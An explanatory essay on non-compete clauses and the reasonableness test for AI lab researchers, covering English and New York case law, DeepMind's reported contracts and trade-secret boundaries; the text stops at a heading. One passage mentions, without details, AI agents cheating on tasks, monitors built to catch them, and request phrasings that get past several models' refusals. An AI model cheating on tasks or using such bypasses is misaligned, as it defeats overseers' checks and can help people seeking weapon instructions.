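# Non-compete clauses for frontier AI researchers and the reasonableness test for restraints of trade

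## What is a non-compete clause, and which AI researchers work under one?

A non-compete clause is a promise in an employment contract not to work for a competing business, or start one, for a set time after leaving the job. It is a type of restraint of trade, which is any contract term that limits a person's freedom to work or do business. *A Competition Law Perspective on Why Non-Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (Stephan, 2026) places non-competes in England and Wales under the common law on such restraints, which judges developed case by case. Courts there enforce a non-compete only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. The clause must protect an interest the law recognises as legitimate, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and go no further than that interest requires. Wanting to avoid competition is not a sufficient interest. Courts in New York and many other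 places apply a similar test.

The London law firm Slaughter and May describes non-competes as a long-standing and common protection for employers. Ward-Brennan (2026) writes in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that they are common in technology, finance and insurance because firms there depend on specialists and fear that a leaver will use their intellectual property for a rival. A promise of confidentiality is hard to enforce because the employer can't check whether a former employee is using what they remember at the new firm. A non-compete keeps the person from joining a rival until some of that knowledge is out of date.

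Frontier AI laboratories, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have an obvious use for non-compete clauses because relatively few people know how to train and improve these models, and their knowledge is very valuable to competitors. Some of that knowledge also bears on how safe or dangerous the models are. Courts developed the reasonableness test mainly to weigh an employer's interest against a worker's livelihood, long before they had to consider how a researcher's change of jobs might affect everyone else.

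### The terms in a researcher's contract

A non-compete usually comes with several other terms, and press reports often confuse them. Ruth, an imagined researcher, trains language models at a London laboratory and resigns on 1 January to join a rival. Her contract requires three months' notice, and the laboratory sends her home for all of it.

| Term | What it is | What it stops Ruth from doing | When |
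|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The time between a resignation and the end of the job | Leaving at once; she is still an employee | 1 January to 31 March |
| Garden leave | A period in which a departing employee keeps the job and the salary but must stay away from work and may not start elsewhere | Seeing the laboratory's code, models and plans, or taking another job | 1 January to 31 March |
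| Non-compete clause | A promise not to work for, or start, a competing business for a set time after leaving | Joining the rival or founding one | 1 April to 30 September |
| Non-solicitation clause | A promise not to recruit former colleagues or approach the former employer's customers for a set time | Inviting her old team to follow her | 1 April to 31 March of the next year |
| Confidentiality agreement | A promise not to disclose or use the employer's private information | Telling the rival how her old laboratory trained an unreleased model | From her first day, with no end date |

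Ruth can start at the rival on 1 October, nine months after she resigned. Her old employer pays her for the first three months, but owes her nothing for the other six unless the contract requires payment.

Garden leave is stricter than a non-compete while it lasts. Until the end of March, Ruth may not take any other job, even at a university. From April she may teach, join a government testing body or write software for a hospital, as long as her new employer does not meet the contract's definition of a competitor.

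The laboratory could also have kept her away until October without a non-compete, by giving her nine months' notice and sending her home for all nine. That would have cost it six more months of salary. When the law firm Mishcon de Reya surveyed clients about a possible ban on non-competes, respondents expected some employers to lengthen notice periods and write more aggressive non-solicitation clauses.

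### Google DeepMind and the other laboratories in London

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. In April 2025 the news site Business Insider reported what former employees had said about their contracts. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, non-managerial staff on projects such as Gemini often had six-month non-competes, while senior researchers could have a year. The term also depended on length of service and a person's importance to the company, according to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. The account comes from only four former employees, according to Storyboard18's *Google reportedly paying UK AI staff to do nothing*, which also describes the year as a considerable increase from the six-month notice periods that had been more usual.

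Press accounts disagree about researchers' employment and pay during that year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes a full year of paid garden leave for some senior researchers. Heise reports that DeepMind continues to pay people who no longer work for it. Futurism's *Salad Days* distinguishes paid garden leave from a non-compete of six months to a year during which the former employee gets no pay from Google. A researcher loses time under either arrangement, but also loses income under an unpaid non-compete. Notice periods can change the total wait, so these accounts do not establish its length or the pay a given researcher receives during it. Futurism noted that outsiders did not know which companies DeepMind treats as competitors, because staff often sign non-disclosure agreements alongside their non-competes.

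Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that "we use noncompetes selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The length of DeepMind's reported terms is consistent with the first claim. They fall in the upper part of the typical UK range, which the consultancy CRA (2026) puts at three to twelve months, depending on seniority and industry. But that range covers all industries, and the complaint from inside DeepMind was that AI moves faster than most. One former employee described a year's delay as "forever in AI".

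On 26 March 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president of AI at Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair", asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He called the contracts an "abuse of power" and told people not to sign them. Microsoft recruits from DeepMind, so he had a commercial reason to want the clauses gone.

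DeepMind does not appear to have changed its non-competes in 2026. That November, Google agreed to ease a separate lifelong ban on disparaging the company for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The pressure over non-competes came from would-be employers. Koopman (2026) reports in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* that in September, 22 founders and executives, several of them at British AI startups, signed an open letter against lengthy notice periods, non-competes and garden leave. The signatories called the matter a collective action problem because companies hesitate to drop their restrictions while competitors keep theirs. In October, the government promised legislation, but existing contracts stay as they are until Parliament acts.

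The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have offices in the same district of London as DeepMind. It is not publicly known whether their London contracts contain non-competes, or how long any would last. Having an American parent company doesn't show that a laboratory does without them, since DeepMind has one too.

California, where most US laboratories have their headquarters, does not enforce non-competes. In 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere, and some DeepMind staff in Britain have considered moving there for that reason.

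### How much researchers move

AI researchers often change employers. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, a young US laboratory, some of them drawn back to OpenAI by very large offers. In June, DeepMind lost two researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

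The broadest figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported its analysis in August. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

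So three in five leavers joined one of three direct competitors, at a time when at least some of DeepMind's British staff had non-competes. These figures do not establish whether the clauses have much effect.

They cover DeepMind worldwide, but a researcher in California can ignore a non-compete that might bind a colleague in London. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the London staff eligible for a planned union at about 1,200. Google's word "selectively" suggests that not all of them have non-competes. Even if they all did, and all did research, they would equal less than 6% of the number of people Zeki tracked.

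The ratios are also a poor measure of how freely people leave. A ratio of hires to exits falls when hiring slows, even if exits don't change, and stays high at a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year, against 27% at DeepMind. That difference alone would make their ratios diverge. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to rivals' cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

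Most importantly, the published figures show where researchers went, but not how long they waited before starting. Anthropic's share could still be 25% even if every British leaver who joined it had first spent a year at home. The figures also omit researchers who stayed because of their contracts. Measuring the effect of the clauses would require comparing similar researchers in London and California on how many resign and how many months pass between their last day at one laboratory and their first at the next.

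### Protective and hazardous know-how

When researchers do move, they take with them some safety-relevant know-how, meaning knowledge that affects how safe or dangerous AI systems are. Much of this knowledge, such as which experiments failed and why, never appears in a paper. Nolan also mentions that DeepMind embargoes some sensitive papers for six months, which makes researchers a more important source of this knowledge.

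Some of this know-how is protective, meaning that it makes AI systems safer and the public gains when it spreads. One researcher may have learned how to build a monitor that catches an AI agent cheating on its tasks, and which obvious warning signs are useless. Another may know how to set up the computers that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that a thief cannot copy them. If either joins a rival and does the same job there, the rival's systems become safer without making the old laboratory's systems any worse.

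Hazardous know-how makes dangerous capabilities easier to build or use, so its spread may harm the public. One example is a training method that would let a group with a modest budget produce a model able to break into computer networks. Safety testing can also produce hazardous know-how. If a biologist tests whether a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and corrects each step the model got wrong, the corrected steps are more dangerous than anything the model wrote.

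The same knowledge can help laboratories make their models safer and help people misuse them. Suppose a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals of several companies' models. Engineers at another laboratory who learn of it can train their model to resist it, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use it immediately. Whether the public benefits depends on who learns of it first and how quickly the laboratories can fix their models.

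Commercial value does not follow this division. A laboratory may guard its monitoring methods as closely as its training methods, because customers pay for agents that do not cheat. A non-compete does not follow it either, because whether the clause applies depends on who the next employer is. Until October, Ruth's non-compete would keep her from helping the rival monitor its agents. It would not stop her from taking a hazardous training method in April to a company that does not compete with her old laboratory. Only the confidentiality agreement would prohibit that.

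## How do courts decide whether a restraint of trade is reasonable?

English judges at first refused to enforce any restraint of trade. Lord Wilson's history of the rule, in the UK Supreme Court case *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019), begins in 1414 with John Dyer, a dyer who had promised not to practise his trade for six months. The promise so angered the judge that he swore that if the man suing to enforce it had been in court, he would have jailed him until he paid a fine to the King. In 1601 another court refused to enforce a ban on working as a haberdasher, even though it covered only two towns and lasted only three years.

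A rule this strict also hindered trade. Nobody would pay much for a shop if the seller could open another one next door, and a master who trained an apprentice could end up competing with him. During the 17th century judges began to enforce some limited restraints, and courts are still working out which ones to enforce.

### The main English cases

In Mitchel v Reynolds (1711), a baker handed over the lease of his Holborn bakery to a buyer for five years and promised not to work as a baker elsewhere in Holborn during that time. Chief Justice Parker presumed every restraint invalid unless the person relying on it showed otherwise. He enforced this one because it reached no further than Holborn and lasted no longer than the lease. He thought a ban covering all of England could never be reasonable, because a London tradesman has no reason to care what another does in Newcastle.

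By the time of Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt (1894), some businesses did have competitors that far away. Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish maker of quick-firing guns, had sold his business for £237,000 in cash and £50,000 in shares. When the buyer merged with the Maxim gun company two years later, Nordenfelt promised that for 25 years he would make guns and ammunition only for the merged company, anywhere in the world, and would not compete with it in any other line of business. He then made an agreement with other gun manufacturers. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the promise about other lines of business. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, enforced the promise about guns and ammunition. Nordenfelt's customers were governments all over the world, so a ban limited to England would have done little for the buyer. The English test is still based on Lord Macnaghten's version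 of the rule, which is that a restraint is unenforceable unless it is reasonable in the interests of the parties and of the public.

In *Mason v Provident Clothing and Supply Company* (1913), the House of Lords refused to enforce a non-compete clause because it was wider than the company needed. The clause barred an employee, William Mason, from working for any similar business within 25 miles of London for three years. Mason had worked only in the Islington district, where he went door to door taking orders for vouchers that households spent in local shops and paid off weekly. About a thousand other canvassers covered the rest of London. The company paid Mason commission and could dismiss him on two weeks' notice. It dismissed him in May 1911, and he soon joined a competitor in Islington.

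In *Herbert Morris, Ltd v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords addressed an argument that a company's lawyers had made three years earlier, that an employer may keep rivals from benefiting from the skill and knowledge it gives its workers. Saxelby had worked as a draughtsman and then an engineer for Herbert Morris, which made lifting machinery. He had promised that for seven years after leaving he would not help to make or sell pulley blocks, overhead runways or travelling cranes anywhere in the United Kingdom. The House of Lords ruled against the company. Lord Parker said he could find no case in which a court had upheld an employee's promise not to compete merely because the job had taught the employee how to compete. Courts had upheld such promises only where the employee might exploit trade secrets or personal influence over customers.

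The dispute in Tillman was over the words "interested in" in a non-compete clause. Egon Zehnder, an executive recruitment firm, hired Tillman in 2004. Her contract said that for six months after leaving she could not "engage or be concerned or interested in" any business competing with the parts of the group she had worked with in her last year. She left in January 2017 to join a competitor. She accepted that the clause covered her new job, but argued that "interested" would also stop her from owning even one share in a competitor. Egon Zehnder conceded that a ban on shareholding would be unreasonable. Tillman had no plans to buy shares, but both sides agreed that this made no difference.

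The High Court judge, Mr Justice Mann, decided that "interested" did not cover shares, and granted an injunction. The Court of Appeal decided that it did, and held the whole clause unenforceable. The Supreme Court agreed that the word covered shares, but deleted "or interested" and held that the firm could enforce the rest.

### Why a seller may be bound more tightly than an employee

Nordenfelt, who had sold his business, had to stay out of the gun trade for 25 years, while Saxelby, a former employee, could go straight back to making cranes. The main reason for the difference is that the buyer of a business has paid for its goodwill, meaning the customers it can expect to keep. A seller who sets up again nearby takes back part of what the buyer paid for. Lord Macnaghten cited a country proverb on this point, that you may not "sell the cow and sup the milk". The promise not to compete also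 helps the seller, because the business would sell for less without it.

An employer has not bought the worker's future custom in this way. As Lord Parker said in Saxelby's case, an employer who forbids competition is trying to gain a special advantage rather than protect something it already has. Lord Macnaghten also thought that buyers and sellers bargain more freely than employers and people looking for work.

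Some employers try to benefit from this difference. The Employment Lawyers Association's *Reform of Non Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2026), a response to a government consultation, describes employers putting restraints into share plans and partnership agreements, where courts may allow them to last much longer than in an employment contract. A researcher who founds an AI company and sells it to a larger laboratory could therefore face a longer ban than the company's other researchers.

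### The steps, applied to a sales manager

Daniel, a hypothetical sales manager, looks after 40 Yorkshire hotels for a Leeds company that supplies only coffee machines. When he took the job, he promised that for twelve months after leaving he would not be "employed by or interested in any business in Yorkshire that supplies coffee machines or other catering equipment". A separate clause bars him from dealing with his old customers for the same period. He resigns to sell coffee machines for a rival in Leeds, and his employer goes to court.

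The judge starts with what the clause means. The word "interested" would prevent Daniel from owning shares in a competitor, as it did for Tillman. Where a clause has both a lawful and an unlawful meaning, the Supreme Court says the judge may choose the lawful one only if it is a realistic reading of the words. "Catering equipment" can't realistically be read to exclude ovens and dishwashers, so the clause covers businesses that don't compete with Daniel's employer.

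The employer then has to prove that it has a legitimate interest to protect. The Employment Lawyers Association lists trade secrets, other confidential information, customer relationships, goodwill and a stable workforce, and notes that courts can recognise other interests. Daniel's employer can rely on his relationships with the hotel managers and on his knowledge of what each hotel pays and when its contract ends. It can't rely on his skill at selling, even if he learned it there.

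The company must also prove that the clause goes no further than those interests need. The judge looks at the kinds of work the clause rules out, the area it covers and how long it lasts. The limit to Yorkshire is easy to defend because all 40 hotels are there. Twelve months is defensible if the hotels sign yearly contracts, since each contract will come up for renewal once while Daniel is away. That period would be much harder to defend if the company changed its prices every quarter and could introduce his successor to every hotel within three months. The bans on shareholding and on other catering equipment are too wide.

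Daniel's best argument is that he has already promised not to deal with the 40 hotels. Courts will not enforce a non-compete if a milder restraint would protect the employer adequately, so his employer must explain why that promise is not enough. It could answer that Daniel might give the hotels' prices and renewal dates to a new colleague, who could then undercut the company without Daniel speaking to any of them. Daniel would be breaking his duty of confidence, but his old employer would struggle to find out.

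The judge considers all this as at the date of the agreement, not the date Daniel left. If he had signed as a trainee with no customers of his own, his later promotion would not make an unreasonable clause enforceable. Egon Zehnder promoted Tillman repeatedly but never replaced her 2003 contract, so the courts had to assess the original terms. The employer's expectations at signing may still help its case. In Tillman's case, Mr Justice Mann noted that the firm had thought her "a bit special" and expected to promote her.

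This rule could cause difficulty for an AI laboratory that hires someone for a routine job and later moves them to its most secret project. The laboratory could ask for a new promise then, but the Employment Lawyers Association advises employers who do this to give the worker something specific in return.

English judges usually consider fairness to the worker as part of whether the clause is reasonable between the parties, rather than as a separate condition. Daniel can still sell coffee machines outside Yorkshire, or hotel furniture inside it, so he can earn a living. The employer's own conduct may matter more, because an employer that seriously breaks the employment contract cannot rely on its restraints, however reasonable they are. If Daniel had resigned because the company withheld his commission, he could probably have joined the rival the next day.

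Daniel has the burden of proving harm to the public. According to Brightmine's *Bull v Pitney Bowes Ltd* (1966), a short summary of a High Court case, the employer must show that the restraint is no more than its interests require, but the employee can still defeat it by showing that it is contrary to the public interest. Daniel is unlikely to show this, because hotels in Yorkshire can buy coffee machines from plenty of other sellers.

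Since the clause is too wide in two places, the employer needs severance, which is the removal of the unreasonable words. An English judge will do this if the words can be crossed out without adding to or changing what is left (the "blue pencil test"), and if the employer shows that the deletion makes no major change to the overall effect of the restraints. Here the judge can delete "or interested in" and "or other catering equipment". The clause would still stop Daniel from working for a supplier of coffee machines in Yorkshire, which was its main purpose.

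Finally, the judge decides whether to grant an injunction. Employers usually ask for one long before a trial, and normally have to show only that there is a serious question to be tried. The employer also promises to compensate the worker if the court later decides the injunction was wrong. But a short non-compete may expire before trial, in which case the early decision settles the dispute. For that reason, both sides in Tillman agreed that Mr Justice Mann should look more closely at who was likely to be right. If Daniel's employer has proved everything it needed to, it will probably get an injunction for the rest of the twelve months.

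### How much of a bad clause can a court save?

Under the blue pencil test, the outcome can depend heavily on how the clause is worded. A judge in 1920 gave an example that the Supreme Court repeated in 2019. If a worker promises not to trade "in Birmingham or within 100 miles", a court can delete "or within 100 miles" and enforce the ban in Birmingham. If the promise is not to trade "within 100 miles of Birmingham", no deletion would leave a ban on Birmingham alone, so the whole promise fails.

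The same is true of time. If twelve months is too long for Daniel, the judge can't cross out "twelve" and write "six", even if six months would have been reasonable, so the clause would give his employer no protection. An employer that is unsure how long a court will accept therefore has good reason to choose the shorter period.

Courts have limited severance to discourage employers from writing overly broad clauses. In Mason's case, Lord Moulton warned that an employer could write an absurdly wide clause, knowing that "the terror and expense of litigation" would make most workers obey it. If a worker challenged it, the court would trim the clause and the employer would still get the most it could lawfully have asked for.

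In Attwood v Lamont (1920), the Court of Appeal responded to this worry with a much stricter rule. A Kidderminster outfitter had made his tailor promise not to work in any of a list of clothing trades. The court refused to delete the other trades so that it could enforce the ban on tailoring, because it regarded the list as a single promise. It also suggested that a court should delete words only where the excess is trivial or technical. But other courts later treated a list of places as several promises and deleted some of them, and it was hard to see how a list of trades differed.

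The Supreme Court overruled Attwood in Tillman's case, but it still wanted courts to be cautious about severance, because most workers cannot negotiate these terms or afford to fight them. The decision makes it less risky for employers to write a clause too widely, as long as a judge can remove the excess by deleting words. As a possible deterrent, Lord Wilson invited arguments about legal costs and warned that there might be "a sting in the tail" for the firm.

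### Section 188 and the New York test

Section 188 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a standard American statement of the test. The Restatement is a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, though they do not have to. Under section 188, a promise not to compete is unreasonable if it restricts the worker more than is needed to protect the employer's legitimate interest, or if the hardship to the worker and the likely injury to the public outweigh the employer's need.

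The second ground differs from the usual English approach because the judge can add the worker's hardship to the public's injury. Suppose a year away from work would do some damage to a researcher's career and delay some useful work. Neither harm alone may be enough to defeat the clause, but together they might be. In England, once the employer had shown that the clause was reasonable between the two of them, she would have to prove that the harm to the public was serious enough by itself to defeat it.

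In BDO Seidman v. Hirshberg (1999), New York's highest court held that a restraint is reasonable only if it is no greater than the employer's legitimate interest requires, does not impose undue hardship on the employee, and does not injure the public. Hardship is therefore a separate condition in New York, whereas English judges tend to consider it as part of the general question of reasonableness.

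Hirshberg was an accountant in the Buffalo office of BDO Seidman. To become a manager, he had to agree that if he served any of the office's clients within 18 months of leaving, he would pay the firm one and a half times what it had charged that client in the client's last year with the firm. The agreement allowed him to compete, but the court tested it as a restraint because the payment would discourage him from competing. After he left, the firm claimed he had taken 100 clients who had been paying it a total of $138,000 a year.

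The court decided the firm could protect only the client relationships that the employee had built through his work there. The firm had no legitimate interest in clients he had never dealt with there, or in those he had brought with him through his own contacts. The court enforced the agreement for the remaining clients and sent the case back for a decision on how much he owed.

An English judge could not have done that, because no words in the agreement separated one group of clients from another. New York courts can narrow a clause without striking out words, but they also consider how the employer obtained it. The employer must show that it did not overreach or use its bargaining power coercively, and that it sought in good faith to protect a legitimate interest. It counted in BDO Seidman's favour that Hirshberg had signed on promotion rather than as a condition of being hired. Section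 184 of the Restatement similarly allows a court to enforce part of a term only if the party seeking enforcement obtained the term in good faith and by fair dealing.

A New York judge who found twelve months too long for Daniel could hold him to six, provided his employer had behaved fairly. Canada's Supreme Court has kept the strict approach of Attwood v Lamont, while New Zealand's parliament has given judges the power to rewrite an unreasonable restraint.

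American and English law can also differ when the employer ends the job. *Noncompetes in a Downsizing World* (Sullivan, 2021) examines a rule in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Employment Law (2015), under which an employer cannot enforce a non-compete against someone it dismissed without cause. Sullivan supports the rule but found only a few cases on the point, most of them in its favour. English courts ask whether the employer broke the contract, so a laboratory that makes a researcher redundant with full notice and pay may still be able to enforce a reasonable non-compete.

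The rules on early injunctions are stricter for employers in New York's federal courts. An employer must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm and that the injunction is in the public interest. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York applied these requirements to former staff of the software company Palantir in *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al*. The employer must also show either that it is likely to win at trial, or that there are serious questions to be tried and refusing the injunction would harm it much more than granting it would harm the worker. At that stage the employer must persuade the judge about the public interest, whereas an English worker who objects to a restraint on public grounds must prove the harm.

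### Predictability and cost

The main complaint about the test is that people can't predict how a case will end. A county court judge granted an injunction against Mason, the next court removed it, the Court of Appeal restored it and the House of Lords removed it for good. In Tillman, three courts gave three different answers about the words "or interested". Lord Wilson admitted that the blue pencil test can work "capriciously".

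These examples probably make the law look less predictable than it is, because people tend to appeal when the answer is unclear. A lawyer could tell a sandwich maker with a two-year non-compete that no English court would enforce it. The outcome is harder to predict for a senior worker who knows real secrets and whose clause is only a little longer or wider than the employer needs. Many AI researchers are in that position.

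The Employment Lawyers Association, whose roughly 7,400 members act for both workers and employers, replies that the common law has "functioned well". Judges can fit their decision to the facts of each case, which a fixed rule would not allow. The government reached a similar view in 2018, after most respondents to a consultation defended the existing law. The association accepts that some employers use unreasonable clauses as a deterrent, but it blames this on workers' poor understanding of their contracts and the cost of going to court, rather than on the test.

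That is a good defence of how judges decide cases, but it is less convincing when applied to how the law affects most workers. The association itself says that employees are more likely to obey a non-compete than to risk an expensive case, and that an employer is penalised for a bad clause only at the end of a legal process few employees begin. Someone deciding whether to resign needs to know what a court would do, and under a flexible test even a good lawyer may only be able to guess.

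Frontier researchers are better placed than most employees to challenge a non-compete in court, because they or the laboratory hiring them can often afford to, unlike Mason, whom the law report lists as a pauper. But they still face delays. Tillman had planned to start her new job on 1 May 2017. Although the courts hurried her case, the Court of Appeal didn't release her from the clause until 21 July, nine days before it would have expired anyway.

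## Which parts of an AI researcher's knowledge may an employer protect?

A laboratory that wants to enforce a non-compete clause against a researcher has to identify a legitimate interest, which will usually be its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The general skill and knowledge that a worker builds up in a job belong to the worker. Saxelby could therefore take his engineering skill to another crane maker, even though he had learned much of it at Herbert Morris.

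### The line between a secret and a skill

People can't leave their skill behind when they resign, so an employer that owned it could decide whether they worked in their trade at all. If the employer kept them out, the public would lose the use of their skill too. The employer has also already benefited from having a more skilled worker during the job. Trade secrets are different because a worker can usually do the same kind of job elsewhere without them.

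The hard cases concern things a worker remembers. In Printers & Finishers v Holloway (1964), a flock-printing company wanted to stop its former factory manager from using what he remembered of its machinery and methods. Mr Justice Cross accepted that a former employee may have to keep a secret he has memorised, such as a formula. But he would protect only information that an ordinary honest and intelligent person would recognise as separate from the rest of what he knew, and as his old employer's property. A manager who remembered how the factory had got round some difficulty might not realise that other factories did it differently, so he could hardly obey an order not to use that knowledge.

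Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986) concerned a sales manager who left to set up his own business selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He had not signed a non-compete, so his old employer argued that its customers' names, delivery routes and prices were secret. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said judges should consider whether the worker regularly handled confidential material, how secret the information was, whether the employer had stressed that it was confidential, and how easily the worker could separate it from what he was free to use.

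An AI laboratory should be able to satisfy most of these points, since it can show that it restricts access and warns its staff. The last one is harder, because researchers learn the laboratory's secrets and develop their own skills through the same experiments.

The employer must also identify its secrets. In FSS Travel and Leisure Systems v Johnson (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a one-year non-compete against a programmer of travel-booking software because his employer had not identified secrets distinct from his skill and experience. American courts increasingly make a similar demand of companies that sue over trade secrets, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. The firm warns that AI companies tend to claim too much, including information that people in the field already know.

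### What a researcher takes to the next job

Ruth, the researcher who left a London laboratory for a rival, knows many things the rival would like to know. A court would probably sort them as follows.

| What Ruth has or knows | Probable status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model weights | Trade secret | They are files, separate from anything she knows, and the laboratory restricts access to them |
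| Training recipes and data mixtures (the stages and settings of training, and the proportions of each type of data) | Trade secret if specific and unpublished | A rival would have to run costly experiments to find them |
| Results of failed experiments | Trade secret if specific; skill once they become a general caution | They save a rival money, but she can't forget them |
| Unreleased plans | Trade secret until release | A rival could change its own plans in response |
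| Judgement about which experiments will work | General skill and knowledge | She can't separate it from her ability to do research |
| Published methods | Free for anyone to use | They are no longer secret |

When DeepMind embargoes a paper for six months, the method in it may be a trade secret, but only until DeepMind or another laboratory publishes it. Even after methods are published, a researcher knows which of them her laboratory uses and which it tried and dropped, and that knowledge may still be secret.

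Recipes are hard to classify because people remember them more or less precisely. Ruth may remember that her laboratory raised the share of computer code to 30% in the last stage of training. She would recognise that figure as the laboratory's property, so Mr Justice Cross's test would probably protect it. She may also sense that more code late in training makes models better at reasoning. If researchers elsewhere suspect the same, this looks more like general knowledge. When she designs the rival's next training run, she will have to choose a figure, and if she chooses 30% she may not know whether she remembered it or worked it out.

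Failed experiments raise a similar problem. Suppose the laboratory spent £5 million finding out that a training method stops working on large models. A rival that knew this could save that money. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, says that costly research proving that a process will not work can be a trade secret. It is much less clear how a court could enforce this. If a new colleague suggests the method and Ruth says she would rather try something else, she has used the result without disclosing it, and a judge is unlikely to order her to spend the rival's money on a method she knows will fail.

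A researcher's judgement may be worth more to a rival than any single result, and it is the part of her knowledge that her old employer has the weakest claim to. New York law gives employers slightly more protection. In Reed, Roberts Associates v. Strauman (1976), the state's highest court said that an employer may also enforce a restraint if the worker's services are unique or extraordinary. A laboratory could try this argument against a famous researcher, but it would need to show more than that she is very good at her job.

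None of these categories depends on what the knowledge does for safety, so a laboratory can keep protective know-how secret too.

### Why employers ask for a non-compete as well

Ruth's confidentiality agreement already covers all of these secrets, but an employer might want a non-compete clause as well. Mr Justice Cross said that if the flock printers thought their staff would inevitably carry secrets away in their heads, they should have obtained promises limiting where the staff could work afterwards.

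Lord Denning made the same point in Littlewoods v Harris (1977). Harris, a senior executive in Littlewoods' mail-order business, had resigned to join its main rival. Lord Denning thought confidential information was so hard to separate from an employee's other knowledge, and a breach so hard to prove, that a time-limited non-compete could be the only practical protection. The Court of Appeal enforced Harris's twelve-month clause.

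Theft is even harder to prove in AI. If a salesman takes a customer list, his old employer will notice when the customers start getting calls, but a stolen training method leaves no such sign. Beck Reed Riden point out that even the people who build large models can't fully explain how they work, so an outsider has little chance of tracing one capability to one stolen file.

Courts can sometimes infer theft from how quickly a competitor develops its technology. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a self-driving car company accused former executives of copying its code for a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction.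 This reasoning would be less useful against a frontier AI laboratory, which often releases models with new capabilities and has the staff and computers to develop them itself.

These difficulties justify a non-compete for some kinds of knowledge better than for others. Copying files usually leaves traces. In the Palantir case in New York, a defendant, Joanna Cohen, sent herself company documents on the day she resigned, and the transfer set off an alert in Palantir's IT system. A laboratory can therefore rely largely on access controls and its confidentiality agreement to protect code and weights. A non-compete adds the most protection for the recipes, results and plans that a researcher remembers, which are also the hardest to distinguish from skill. However, it also restricts researchers who would have kept that information confidential.

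### Inevitable disclosure

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, some American courts allow an employer to argue that a former employee, however honest, could not do the new job without using the employer's secrets. An employer can use this argument to show that it will suffer irreparable harm unless the court enforces a non-compete. It can also use the argument to ask the court to keep the worker out of the job when there is no non-compete, which is much more controversial.

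In IBM v. Papermaster (2008), the doctrine supported a written clause. Mark Papermaster had worked at IBM for 26 years and was one of its leading experts on the "Power" family of microprocessors. He had promised not to work for a competitor for a year after leaving. In October 2008 he resigned to run the engineering of Apple's iPod and iPhone. The federal court in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction because it thought he would inevitably draw on what he knew about microprocessors when choosing them for Apple's devices. IBM did not have to show that he had taken documents or meant to reveal anything. The parties settled, and he started at Apple in April 2009.

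The decision is open to criticism because the court's reasoning made it hard to distinguish the knowledge IBM could protect from the general skill an experienced engineer uses to choose good microprocessors. IBM's servers and Apple's phones were also very different products.

Other decisions have limited the doctrine. In EarthWeb v. Schlack (1999), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York warned that without evidence of actual misuse, judges should apply the doctrine only in the rarest cases, because it can impose a non-compete that the worker never agreed to. In Palantir's case, the same court said that Palantir would struggle to meet the doctrine's requirements. Quoting Papermaster, the court said the new job must be "nearly identical" to the old one, so that the worker could not reasonably do it without the secrets.

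Cohen's own behaviour gave Palantir better evidence. She had deleted the documents from her laptop after sending them to her phone, and could not give a specific reason for needing them. The court inferred a risk that she would ignore her obligations again. It ordered her to keep her promise of confidentiality, but did not bar her from working for her new employer, the AI company Percepta. She still lost time, because in November 2025 she and a colleague had agreed not to work for Percepta until the court ruled on Palantir's request, and the court did not hold its hearing until 27 January 2026.

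California rejects inevitable disclosure. In Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), a state appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, which California law forbids. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act takes a middle position, allowing a judge to put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. English law has no separate doctrine of inevitable disclosure. An English employer can use similar reasoning to defend a written non-compete, as Littlewoods did, but would find it very hard to get a court to impose one later.

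If New York law applied, the inevitable disclosure doctrine would fit Ruth's move better than it fit Papermaster's, because the rival laboratory wants her for the same work on the same kind of model. If both laboratories were in California, her old employer would need evidence of something she had done.

### The lawsuits over departing staff

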